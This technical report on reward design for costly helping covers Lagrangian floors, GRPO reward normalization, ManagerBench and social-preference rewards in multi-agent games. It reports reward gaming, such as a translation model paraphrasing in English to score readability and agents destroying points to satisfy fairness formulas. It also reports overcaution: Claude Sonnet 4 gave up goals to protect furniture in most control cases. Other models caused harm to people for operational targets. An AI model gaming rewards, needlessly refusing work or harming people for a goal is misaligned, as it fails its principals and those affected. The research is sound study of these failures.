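One way to put the trade-off into training is to reward the agent with a weighted sum, *R* = own points + *w* × the other's points. The weight *w* sets the most points the agent should give up for each point the other gains. Alternatively, the developer can train the agent to score as well as it can on its task while keeping the average benefit to others, *B*, at or above a chosen minimum, *d*.

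Training algorithms can't enforce a floor directly, so they usually turn it into a weight that changes as training goes on. The agent maximises its task score plus λ × (*B* − *d*), where λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. After each batch of attempts, the algorithm applies the update

λ ← max(0, λ + η(*d* − *B*))

where η sets the size of the steps. If the agent helps too little, λ rises and help earns more reward. If it helps more than the floor requires, λ falls, though never below zero. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give the same rule with the signs reversed, because they put a ceiling on unwanted behaviour. The multiplier does the job of *w*, except that the algorithm sets its value.

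The two designs can produce the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour when the costs change. Suppose each episode gives the agent one chance to bring someone 10 points, at a cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. An agent with *w* = 0.4 helps whenever the cost is below 4, which is 40% of the time, so *B* is 4. A floor of *d* = 4 produces the same behaviour, with λ settling at 0.4.

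| Range of costs | Share of chances taken at *w* = 0.4 | Points given up per episode | Share taken at *d* = 4 | Points given up per episode | Final λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 40% | 0.8 | 40% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0 to 20 | 20% | 0.4 | 40% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0 to 1 | 100% | 0.5 | 40% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

When helping requires giving up more points, an agent with a fixed weight helps less. With a floor, λ rises instead. With η = 0.05, λ goes from 0.4 to 0.5 after the first batch, to 0.575 after the second (if the agent fully adapts each time) and eventually to 0.8. At that point the agent gives up as many as 8 points to provide 10. A floor of 12 would be worse, because no agent could reach it. λ would rise for as long as training lasted, and the agent would end up helping no matter how many points it had to give up.

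When the agent loses little by helping, the fixed weight again gets the better result, because the agent helps at every opportunity. Under the floor, it helps in the easiest 40% of cases and ignores the rest, although helping in the rest would lose it at most 1 point for every 10 it provided.

A weighted sum therefore suits ordinary favours, where the right amount of help depends on its cost. A floor makes more sense for a duty that the developer wants the agent to meet even at a high cost. Training can include both. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) puts fixed weights on soft objectives and multipliers on hard ones.

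A developer who sets a floor still has to choose an exchange rate. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), loosening a limit on harmfulness made a model more helpful but less harmless, and the researchers chose a limit of 1.495 because it gave a good balance between the two. Anyone who picks a limit that way is picking a weight indirectly. But the final λ shows what that weight is, so a developer who sees 0.8 and finds it excessive can lower the floor.

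Girgis and colleagues limit how often a specified behaviour occurs, which suggests a better constraint here. A developer could require that the agent refuse clearly worthwhile help in at most 5% of cases and make useless sacrifices in at most 1%. This would cover both kinds of mistake, but the developer would still need a *w* to decide which cases count as clearly worthwhile.

### Safe RLHF and its fixed-weight rivals

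Dai and colleagues brought the constrained form into language model training in 2023. Their "cost" was the harmfulness of a response, not something the model gave up. They trained one model to predict which response people found more helpful and another to predict which they found more harmful, then maximised the first score while keeping the second below a limit. After three rounds on Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%. Human judges also rated the final model considerably more helpful than the original.

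For comparison, they trained models on a weighted sum with seven fixed weights on harmfulness, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 and above sacrificed helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 and below sacrificed harmlessness. GPT-4 judged even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, to be worse than the moving multiplier.

This is weaker evidence for constraints than it looks. In the worked example above, a fixed weight equal to the final λ produces the same behaviour as the floor, and the theory of constrained optimisation gives a similar result under fairly general conditions. The advantage that Dai and colleagues found probably came from adjusting the weight during training, or from not having a good value among the seven fixed weights they tested, so it doesn't show that constraints express what people want better than fixed weights do.

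They also had to weaken the constraint. They first required every response to meet it, which reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee, and then required only that responses meet it on average. If a minimum level of help were likewise set only on average, an agent could meet it by being generous to the people who are easy to help and neglecting everyone else. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions successors that replace the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability.

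### When one objective crowds out the other

Writing *w* = 0.4 into a reward doesn't ensure that the agent learns a weight of 0.4. The mismatch often arises in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training algorithm. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces that response.

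When developers add several rewards together before computing the advantage, the advantage depends mostly on the reward that varies most. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5. If the two are uncorrelated, the paper's formula gives a correlation with the advantage of 0.20 for the first reward and 0.98 for the second.

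They then trained small models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. A Llama model raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 by avoiding difficult Japanese words, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, it paraphrased the text in English instead of translating it and scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's only 36% of the time.

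Some rewards are also easier to earn than others. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A small model learned to be brief within about 100 training steps, and its accuracy dropped at first. In a larger model, cutting the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Similarly, an agent could help just as often after a developer halves the weight on helping.

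Liu and colleagues got better results by giving the reward for brevity only when the answer was correct. Combined with their own training method, this raised the larger model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 53% to 58%, although 12% of its answers now ran over the limit, up from almost none. A similar condition could stop an agent from collecting a reward for help that never arrived. But making the reward for help conditional on the agent finishing its own task would be a mistake, because it would set *w* to zero whenever helping means that the task fails.

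### A fix that erases the exchange rate

To stop one reward from dominating, Ichihara et al., Liu et al. and Girgis et al. all divide each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them. This worked well in their experiments. In the Japanese translation task, for instance, the judge preferred the trained Llama model's output to the untrained model's 69% of the time. But none of them trained an agent to help at a cost, and a short calculation shows why dividing rewards this way could go badly wrong for such an agent.

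Suppose that helping on a prompt loses the agent 3 points and gains the other party 8, and that the sampled attempts differ only in whether the agent helps. Once the algorithm divides each party's points by their own standard deviation across the group, the sizes of the loss and the gain no longer matter. Helping lowers the agent's normalized points and raises the other party's by the same amount, so its total is proportional to *w* − 1. At *w* = 0.5, training would discourage helping, even if the benefit were 800 points instead of 8.

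Adding the points first gives the right sign here, because the total is then *wb* − *c*, but the size is still lost. Liu and colleagues show that, in a group of two responses, GRPO assigns the same advantages whether the better response leads by one point or two.

An adaptive multiplier would partly fix this, since λ would keep rising until the agent helped enough to meet the floor. But the agent would have no reason to prefer low-cost opportunities to high-cost ones, because the division would make them all look the same.

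Another option is to subtract the average without dividing, which keeps both the sign and the size. When Liu and colleagues tried this on a task that involved calling software tools, a 1.5-billion-parameter model never learned the required output format, whereas ordinary GRPO got it right 76% of the time. *DVAO* (2026) instead gives more weight to rewards that vary more, on the grounds that variation indicates a stronger learning signal. So researchers disagree about whether to correct for a large variance or exploit it. A developer who cares about a particular *w* should put costs and benefits into common units before training and measure the switch point afterwards.

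### Matched cases that catch over-sacrifice

An agent that always helps would get full marks on a test that contains only situations where it ought to help. Pairing each situation with a close copy in which the agent should refuse fixes this. For *w* = 0.4 and a benefit of 10, one version might set the cost at 2 and the other at 8. A third could keep the cost at 2 but state that the other party no longer needs anything.

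*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) is a large test built on this principle. A language model plays a manager with a target to meet, such as a crop yield, and chooses between two options. One meets the target but harms people, for instance by causing minor injuries among farm workers. The other avoids the harm but performs worse. In a parallel set of control cases, the only damage is to cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, and the gain clearly outweighs it. Giving up the target in these cases benefits practically nobody.

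The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, so it is low if either rate is low. A model that always picked the cautious option or always pursued the target would score zero.

| Model | Avoided harm to people | Accepted damage to objects | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7% | 98% | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% | 67 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 87% | 44% | 59 |
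| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% | 23 |

Claude Sonnet 4 would have looked like the best of these models without the control cases, in which it gave up the target 87% of the time to protect things like furniture. Tossing a coin would earn a combined score of 50, so GPT-5 did only slightly better than chance and Claude Sonnet 4 did much worse. Simhi and colleagues ran the tests in August and September 2025, and newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models would do.

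Simhi and colleagues conclude that the models recognise harm but get their priorities wrong. When asked which option was more harmful to humans, on a scale where 4 means neither, the models gave ratings broadly similar to those of human judges. The conclusion is less secure for Claude Sonnet 4, whose average ratings for the two sets were only 0.6 points apart, compared with 1.9 for humans. It may have had some trouble distinguishing the cases.

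All the models avoided harm more often when it affected 15% of people instead of 5%. Raising the operational gain from 10% to 50% made GPT-4o, Gemini and the Qwen models more willing to cause harm, but barely affected GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. If an agent's choices don't depend on how much its principal would lose, it isn't weighing *c*, at least within that range.

ManagerBench can't be used to set *w*, because a wide range of weights would pass both sets. It also tests whether an agent avoids doing harm, which is different from giving something up to help someone whose trouble the agent didn't cause. The same pairing would easily work for help, but the scenarios shouldn't be used for training. Simhi and colleagues warn that a model could learn the test and still behave badly elsewhere. A developer needs one collection of matched cases for training and another, in different settings, for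 checking.

### The weights that training leaves behind

Even with good comparisons and an algorithm that works properly, training may not give the agent the raters' weighting of cost against benefit. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, tracked a different trade-off, between honesty and kindness, during training. They used an existing cognitive model, a mathematical account of how people make a certain kind of choice. In a typical scenario, a speaker privately gives one to five stars to a cake someone has baked, then chooses one of eight remarks, such as "amazing" or "not amazing".

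In the cognitive model, a remark's utility is a weighted sum of how well it informs the listener, how good it makes the listener feel, and what it conveys about the speaker's balance between honesty and kindness. Remarks with higher utility are more likely, and another parameter, like β in the raters' curve, sets how sharply the likelihood rises with utility. The researchers then inferred the weights that best explained many choices.

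They applied this to two small open models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, which they trained on two preference datasets with two algorithms. As one would expect, UltraFeedback, which stresses truthfulness and following instructions, led to a higher weight on informing, while HH-RLHF, which stresses helpfulness and harmlessness, led to a higher weight on the listener's feelings. But the starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset. Qwen put more weight on informing than Llama did, and training them on the same data didn't eliminate the difference. Most of the change in these weights happened in the first quarter of training.

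If weights on other people's welfare behave this way too, raters with *w* = 0.4 could produce agents with quite different weights, depending on which model the developer starts from. It would also help to measure the switch point early in training, before most of the change has happened. The evidence comes from small models and a single pass through each dataset, and speakers lose no points for telling a kind lie. Murthy and colleagues add that cognitive models rarely work outside the domain they were built for. A similar model of costly help would need its own tests on people first.

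### Who sets the weight when the principal pays

The raters in the example give up nothing when they approve of help at a cost of 4, so their weight may be far higher than that of a customer who pays for the help.

Developers have written rules for conflicts between a principal's interests and other people's, though without numbers. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to care about people other than its principals and to take special responsibility for not causing harm itself. But Anthropic thinks Claude's role should put many limits on stepping in to prevent harms that nobody asked Claude to address. OpenAI's *Model Spec* is stricter, at least on paper. The assistant may pursue only goals that follow from its instructions, which OpenAI ranks by who gave them, and it may not appoint itself an enforcer of law or morality.

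These rules suggest using more than one weight. For harm that the agent would cause, the developer should set a high *w* that no customer can lower, because the people who would suffer have no say in the customer's instructions. For unrequested favours at the principal's expense, the principal has the better claim to decide, so the default should be what principals would approve. A developer could estimate this by asking raters to imagine that the agent is spending their own money. Training cases would also have to state whether the cost comes out of the agent's points or a customer's budget, and the same cost should appear in both forms.

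An operator could then adjust the weight on favours through the prompt. Alternatively, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off only when the model generates text. Either way, the weight needs a minimum when people could be harmed. When Simhi and colleagues added an instruction that only the goal mattered, the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided harming people fell from 56% to under 1%.

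## Rewards computed from what happens to others

When every party's outcome is a score, a program can compute the reward for helping without raters or judges. Researchers have mostly tried this in simple video-game worlds, where agents collect points and their choices affect how many points others can collect. The simplest formula adds the others' points to the agent's own. Other formulas also depend on who has more, and some can reward an agent for destroying points.

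### Adding the others' points

The prosocial sum is the reward from the running example, *R* = own points + *w* × the other's points. Some researchers write it with weights that add up to one:

*R* = *s* × own points + (1 − *s*) × the other's points

Dividing this by *s* gives the first version, with *w* = (1 − *s*)/*s*. The two versions are equivalent because rescaling a reward doesn't change which behaviour earns the most of it. An agent with *s* = 0.5 has *w* = 1, and an agent with *s* = 0.3 counts each of the other's points as 2.3 of its own.

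In larger groups, the developer has to choose whether to add up the others' points or average them. Suppose an agent can give up 3 points so that each of four others gains 2, making *b* 8 in total. At *w* = 0.5, helping changes the agent's reward by 0.5 × 8 − 3 = 1 if the points are added, so it helps, but by 0.5 × 2 − 3 = −2 if they are averaged, so it doesn't. Several of the designs below use the average, which divides the weight on each person by the number of others. A weight that works in a group of two may therefore be far too low in a group of ten.

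The prosocial sum also ignores how the points are divided. At *w* = 1, an agent gets the same reward whether it has 10 points and its neighbour has 2, or they have 6 each.

### Inequity aversion

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula in 1999 in which people dislike unequal outcomes. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned it into a reward for learning agents. For two parties it is

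*U* = own − α × max(other − own, 0) − β × max(own − other, 0)

α is the penalty for each point the agent is behind, and β is the penalty for each point it is ahead. This β is unrelated to the one in the raters' curve. Between two parties, only one penalty can apply at a time. With more than two parties, the formula averages the gaps over all the others.

Take an agent with 10 points whose neighbour has 2, and let it give away 3.

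| | Agent, neighbour | Gap | *U* at β = 0.6 | *U* at β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 10, 2 | 8 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Gives 3 points | 7, 5 | 2 | 5.8 | 6.2 |

Giving raises the agent's utility at β = 0.6 and lowers it at β = 0.4. The threshold is 0.5 because each point given away reduces the agent's own total by 1 and the gap by 2. At β = 0.6, the agent should keep giving until both have 6 points.

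When the agent is ahead, the formula simplifies to (1 − β) × own + β × other, which is a prosocial sum with *w* = β/(1 − β), or 1.5 at β = 0.6 and 0.67 at β = 0.4. When the agent is behind, the formula becomes (1 + α) × own − α × other, so *w* is negative. Inequity aversion therefore gives positive weight to people who have less than the agent and negative weight to people who have more.

As a result, an agent may provide a small benefit but refuse to provide a larger one that requires the same sacrifice. Suppose the agent with 10 points can give up 3 points to provide 8. Helping would leave it with 7 and its neighbour with 10. At β = 0.6, refusing is worth 5.2 and helping is worth 7 − 3α, so the agent refuses if α is above 0.6. The same agent would give up 3 points to provide 3. Fehr and Schmidt argued that α exceeds β for most people, although Hughes and colleagues describe the evidence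 as mixed.

A negative weight also lets an agent that is behind gain by destroying what others have. Setting α to zero removes that incentive. The developer should also keep β below 1, because above 1 an agent that is ahead of everyone gains by throwing away its own points.

### Social value orientation, and a reward for burning points

Psychologists describe how people divide things between themselves and others with an angle, called social value orientation. Picture a graph with the agent's own reward on the horizontal axis and the others' average reward on the vertical axis. An angle of 0° means that the agent has everything, 45° means equal amounts, and 90° means that the others have everything. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a target angle and penalised it for missing the target:

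*U* = own − *m* × |target angle − arctan(others' average / own)|

McKee and colleagues write *w* for the size of the penalty. This report uses *m* instead because the size of the penalty isn't an exchange rate between two parties' points.

The angle depends on the ratio between the rewards and not on their size, so an agent can reach the target angle by destroying its own points. The following example is calculated from the formula, not taken from a reported experiment. An agent with 10 points and a neighbour with 2 is at 11.3°, which is 33.7° short of a 45° target. If the agent destroys 8 of its points, both have 2 and the angle is exactly 45°. The agent scores 10 − 33.7*m* if it keeps the points and 2 if it destroys them, so destroying them scores higher when *m* is above 8/33.7, or about 0.24 points per degree. This is over-sacrifice, because the agent loses 8 points and the neighbour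 gains none.

If the agent could transfer points, it would do better by giving away 4, which also leads to 45° and leaves it with 6. So destroying points benefits the agent only when points can't be transferred, or when much of their value is lost in the transfer. These conditions are common outside games. For example, a coding agent can't give its test results to a colleague, but it can always lower its own by doing its task badly.

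The agent might not discover the loophole gradually. Destroying the first point moves the angle by only 1.2°. At *m* = 0.3, that recovers less than 0.4 points of reward for the point lost, whereas destroying all eight raises the reward from −0.1 to 2. An agent that explores in small steps could therefore miss the loophole, but one that did very badly by accident might learn to do so again.

McKee and colleagues neither discuss this possibility nor rule it out. In their formula, only the agent's own points count against it, which is why *m* has to exceed a threshold. They gave no unit for their weights of 0.1 and 0.2, and they applied the formula to smoothed rewards at every time step, so readers can't tell from the paper which side of the threshold their agents were on.

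A later version closes the loophole. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) adds to the agent's own points a bonus proportional to cos(φ) × own + sin(φ) × others' average, where φ is the angle. For any φ between 0° and 90°, losing points can't raise this reward. But the formula is now a prosocial sum, so the agent no longer aims for any particular division. With the bonus at full strength and φ = 45°, *w* = 0.71/1.71, or about 0.41.

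### Early experiments with apples

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tested these rewards on small neural networks that learned two games from scratch. In Cleanup, five agents earn a point for each apple they eat, but apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are left nearby, and an area that agents strip bare never recovers. Both games are social dilemmas, and in both an agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. Language models have since played games of this kind too.

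Purely selfish learners failed at both games, but Hughes and colleagues found that each half of the inequity aversion formula solved a different one. In Cleanup, the penalty for being ahead worked, though nearly everyone in the group had to have it. In groups of five, two agents ended up doing most of the cleaning. In Harvest, the penalty for being behind worked better, and a single agent with it was enough, because it fined the agents that took too much. The fines used up a large part of what the agents harvested.

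The rewards may have worked partly by making the games easier to learn. An agent that overharvests loses reward only much later, when the apples run out, but it receives the inequity penalty at once. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared. The penalty therefore gave weight to others' rewards and also gave the agent an early signal of its own future losses, and the experiment can't fully separate these two effects.

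Smaller games show the effects on others more clearly. In one, an agent could press a button that sent its remaining apples to another agent. Agents penalised for being ahead pressed it more than selfish agents did, although they could only lose by doing so. In another, the poorer of two agents could delete the richer one's apples but gained nothing by it. Trained agents penalised for being behind did so, which is the levelling down that the formula predicts.

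Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, used simulated natural selection to find the reward formula. A tiny neural network converted everyone's recent points into an extra reward, and the most successful networks survived and mutated. The networks didn't help at all in Cleanup when each agent had its own and selection favoured high individual scores. When all five players shared one network and selection favoured a high group total, the agents did as well as those with the hand-written inequity aversion formula. Separate networks also worked if the game matched cooperative agents with one another, but this required a reliable signal of who was cooperative.

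So a developer who adjusts a social reward until her own agent scores best will probably remove the helping. She has to judge the reward by what the whole group earns. The evolved networks also differed between the games. In Cleanup, selection produced something close to a prosocial sum, since agents only needed to find others' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, it produced a more complex function with two parts of opposite sign.

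McKee and colleagues then asked whether everyone in a group should have the same social value orientation. They trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup and a variant of Harvest. Equality runs from 0, where one agent gets everything, to 1, where all agents get the same amount.

| Target angles in the population | Harvest: total points | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total points | Cleanup: equality |
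|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

A target of 90° causes a problem in populations of pure altruists, because every agent prefers that the points go to others, but some agents still have to take them. Most of these agents specialised in serving, while a few specialised in eating, against their own preferences.

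McKee and colleagues credit diversity for the better results of mixed populations, but their design doesn't isolate its effect. They didn't train a population whose agents all had a target of 75°, so the large total in the last row could come from the average angle rather than diversity. At 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, mixing the angles made little difference, and both kinds of population earned almost nothing in Cleanup. The researchers also chose *m* by testing only altruists, so a different *m* might have made the 45° agents more cooperative.

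### Combining altruism with fairness

A developer might want an agent that cares about both the total and its division, without any incentive to destroy points. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, borrowed a formula from economics that does this:

*U* = (*s* × own^ρ + (1 − *s*) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

At ρ = 1 this is the prosocial sum. As ρ falls, the points of whichever party has less count for more. With *s* = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, an agent with 10 points whose neighbour has 2 gets *U* = 5.2. Giving the neighbour 3 points raises *U* to 6.0, although the total stays at 12. Giving up 3 points to provide the neighbour with 8 raises *U* from 5.2 to 8.4, so this agent accepts the bargain that the inequity-averse agent refused. Destroying 8 of its own points lowers *U* to 2. When *s* is between 0 and 1, extra points for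 either party can only raise *U*.

Wei and colleagues tested the formula on two agents in a hard version of Cleanup, where half of cleaning attempts failed. Both agents learned to clean in nine of ten runs. When they instead rewarded each agent with the average of the two scores, equivalent to a prosocial sum with *w* = 1, one agent cleaned and the other only ate in all ten runs. Agents with the combined formula earned 0.31 points per step in total, compared with 0.18 for agents rewarded with the average. Inequity-averse agents earned 0.14, and both of them cleaned in only two runs.

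The combined agents applied their formula to all their future rewards, while the inequity-averse agents used what each had already earned, so some of the improvement may come from looking ahead rather than from the formula. Giving more weight to others also helped only up to a point. As *s* fell from 0.9 to 0.1, the agents cleaned more and shared the cleaning more evenly, but when *s* was extremely small, they divided both the work and the apples very unequally.

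### How much weight is enough

Even a selfish agent will cooperate if it receives a large enough share of what others earn. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) worked out the smallest share that guarantees cooperation. In their scheme, players sign a binding contract before the game that commits each of them to keep a proportion *s* of its points and divide the rest among the others.

Their main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players chooses whether to give the other 3 points or take 1 point for itself. Giving has a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, so the break-even weight is 1/3. Under the contract, a player that gives loses *s* × 1 of its own income and receives (1 − *s*) × 3 from the other player's. Giving pays when

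3(1 − *s*) > *s*

which means that *s* must be below 3/4. Converting this with *w* = (1 − *s*)/*s* gives 1/3 again, so for two players the smallest transfer is the break-even weight in different notation. In the running example, with a cost of 3 and a benefit of 8, an agent could keep up to 8/11 of its points, or 73%.

When each player's gift of 3 points and each player's transfers are spread equally over all the others, the most that each player can keep falls as the group grows. It is 3/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of players, or 60% for three players, 25% for ten and 3% for a hundred. But if each player's gift goes to one neighbour, and each player transfers points only to the player whose gift it receives, everyone can keep 75% however large the group is. This suggests that a developer should base the reward on the people whom the agent's choices affect, because averaging over everyone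 weakens the incentive.

The guarantee is strong because cooperating becomes the best choice whatever the other players do. But it depends on knowing every payoff in advance, on contracts that players can't break, and on a currency that everyone values equally. A developer can replace the contracts by writing the shares into the reward, but she rarely knows all the payoffs. She should also set the weight above the minimum, because at *s* = 0.74 giving raises a player's income by only 0.04 points, which a learning agent could easily fail to notice.

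### When others' rewards are hidden

Every formula so far requires the training program to know how well the others are doing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their agents had perfect knowledge of one another's rewards, which real systems usually lack. A person doesn't display a score, and another company has no reason to reveal its agent's rewards.

Mohamed and colleagues propose that each agent should estimate others' rewards from its own experience. First, it learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, for instance that eating an apple is worth 1 point. It then applies the same model to what another agent observes and does, which amounts to asking what it would have earned in the other's place. Finally, it puts this estimate into one of the usual formulas. (This differs from coupling an agent to another's internal state, since the agent uses only its own model.)

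Tests of the method covered three games, with eight training runs per design. In the simplest, Escape Room, three of five agents must each lose 1 point to pull a lever so that the other two can leave through a door and earn 10 each. The best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever. The best designs with estimated rewards reached 17, as did agents that saw the true rewards, but the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode. Using a record of who had been ahead in the past spread the lever-pulling across more agents, but the total fell to about a quarter of the optimum because the agents had no signal of whose turn it was.

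In Cleanup, the most productive agents saw the true rewards and used a prosocial sum of them. They collected 1,530 apples per episode, but the poorest agent got nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Agents that used a version of inequity aversion with estimated rewards collected about 12% fewer apples but divided both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. Hiding the true rewards probably isn't what made these agents fairer, because their design also differed in another way. It predicted each agent's future earnings, so an agent busy cleaning didn't look poor when apples were about to grow for it.

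Without that prediction, a strong penalty for being ahead made agents with the true rewards stop eating apples altogether. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the point-burning example. Part of the explanation is that, in the step-by-step version of inequity aversion, the penalty applies to a running total that fades gradually, so the agent is penalized for the same apple again and again. If the total keeps 97.5% of its value at each step, as in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, each apple counts for the equivalent of 40 steps. An agent that stays ahead of everyone then loses up to 40 × 0.05 = 2 points for an apple worth 1, even with β = 0.05, the value that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results. A small β can therefore have the same effect as a β above 1 in the one-off formula.

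The method worked less well in Mohamed and colleagues' version of Harvest. Agents with estimated rewards could double the selfish agents' total, but agents with the true rewards earned even more, though most of the benefit went to one agent. When agents saw only the area around them, inequity aversion with predicted earnings collapsed because it reacted to earnings gaps that didn't exist. Performance held up better with a design that left the reward unchanged and used the estimates to adjust how strongly training reinforced each action.

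During training, these agents still had access to everything the others observed and did. An assistant sees much less of its user, and nothing of most people its work affects.

### Points that stand for different things

An agent that estimates others' rewards from its own experience is also wrong whenever they want different things. In one test, Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth 2 points to two of the five agents in Cleanup and 1 point to the rest. The agents still cooperated, but none learned to leave more apples for those who valued them more. Agents that saw the true rewards didn't learn this either, so accurate estimates alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

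A coding agent's test results and a colleague's lost hours, unlike game points, have no common unit, so the designer has to convert one into the other. With the prosocial sum, an error in this conversion has the same effect as an error in *w*. If the designer counts the colleague's hours at twice their proper value, the agent behaves as if *w* were twice as large.

Formulas that compare the two parties need a common zero as well as a common unit. Suppose both scores in the earlier example start at 100 instead of 0, so the agent has 110 and its neighbour has 102. The gap is still 8 points, but the angle rises from 11° to 43°, and the agent appears to have almost met a target of 45°. Inequity aversion is unaffected when both scores shift by the same amount, but not when only one does. It is hard to say what it would mean for a coding agent to be "ahead" of the person it works for. For most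 jobs outside games, the prosocial sum is the safer starting point, because it only requires the developer to put a value on changes for each party.

### Who earned the shared reward

The benefit *b* counts only what the agent's act changed, but the formulas above use how much the others have, however they got it. For example, the utility of the inequity-averse agent with 10 points and β = 0.6 rises from 5.2 to 10 if its neighbour finds 8 points by luck, even though the agent has done nothing.

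*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes the same difficulty for teams that share a single reward. When one member does something useful while another gets in the way, the shared reward doesn't show who earned it. Hughes and colleagues add that such misleading rewards become a bigger problem as the number of agents grows.

With the prosocial sum, luck that the agent doesn't influence should cancel out over many attempts, since it is as likely to follow a selfish act as a helpful one, but this can take a long time. Suppose a helpful act brings others 8 points in total, while the scores of four others vary independently from episode to episode, each with a standard deviation of 10. The total of their scores then has a standard deviation of 20. To detect the effect of helping at two standard errors, a learner needs about 50 episodes with the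 act and 50 without it. With 99 others, it needs about 1,240 of each. Raising *w* doesn't help, because it magnifies the luck as much as the benefit.

The direct solution is to run each episode twice from the same starting point, once with the helpful act and once without it, and reward the agent only for the difference in how others fare. A simulator can do this with extra computing time. Outside a simulator, each episode happens only once, so someone has to estimate how others would have fared without the help.

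## Training language models on games where helping costs points

In a matrix game, each of two players picks one of two moves, and a table lists both players' points for every combination. The table shows the cost and benefit of helping, so nobody has to estimate how the other player would have fared without the help. This makes matrix games convenient for training language models to give up points. But a language model already has habits learned from human writing, and it reads the words of the prompt as well as the numbers. When its play changes, it can be hard to tell whether it has learned to weigh points or to favour a particular word in the prompt.

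### Moral rewards in place of raters

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model, on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players play each other repeatedly. They computed rewards from the players' moves instead of using human preference data. Each cell lists the agent's points first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
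|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

As in Willis and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates always gives up 1 point and gives the other player 3, so the break-even weight is 1/3. Tennant and colleagues showed the model the payoff table and both players' last moves, then asked it for the move that would earn the most points. They called the moves action1 and action2 and never mentioned cooperation. They tried four rewards, each with a penalty of 6 for any answer that wasn't one of the two moves.

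| Reward | If the agent cooperates | If the agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | 3 or 0 | 4 or 1 |
| Sum of both players' points | 6 or 4 | 4 or 2 |
| Norm against betraying cooperators | 0 | −3 if the other cooperated last time, otherwise 0 |
| Own points plus norm | 3 or 0 | 4 or 1, minus 3 if the other cooperated last time |

(Where a cell gives two numbers, the first applies if the other player cooperates in the current round.)

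The sum is the prosocial sum at *w* = 1, so cooperating always raises it by 2. The norm is easier to apply outside a game, because the trainer needs to know only the other player's last move, not their points. But like a flat bonus for helping, the norm ignores the size of the benefit.

The models trained for 1,000 episodes, mainly against tit-for-tat, a program that copies its opponent's last move. When rewarded for its own points, the model learned to defect, even though steady cooperation against tit-for-tat earns 3 points a round and steady defection earns 1. Training probably scored each move only by that round's points, so the model wasn't penalized for the retaliation in the next round. When trained on the norm, the model almost stopped defecting against cooperators. It also cooperated more in general, which the norm didn't reward. When trained on the sum, it learned mutual cooperation.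 Models trained first for 500 episodes on their own points and then for 500 on a moral reward ended up playing much like those trained only on the moral reward.

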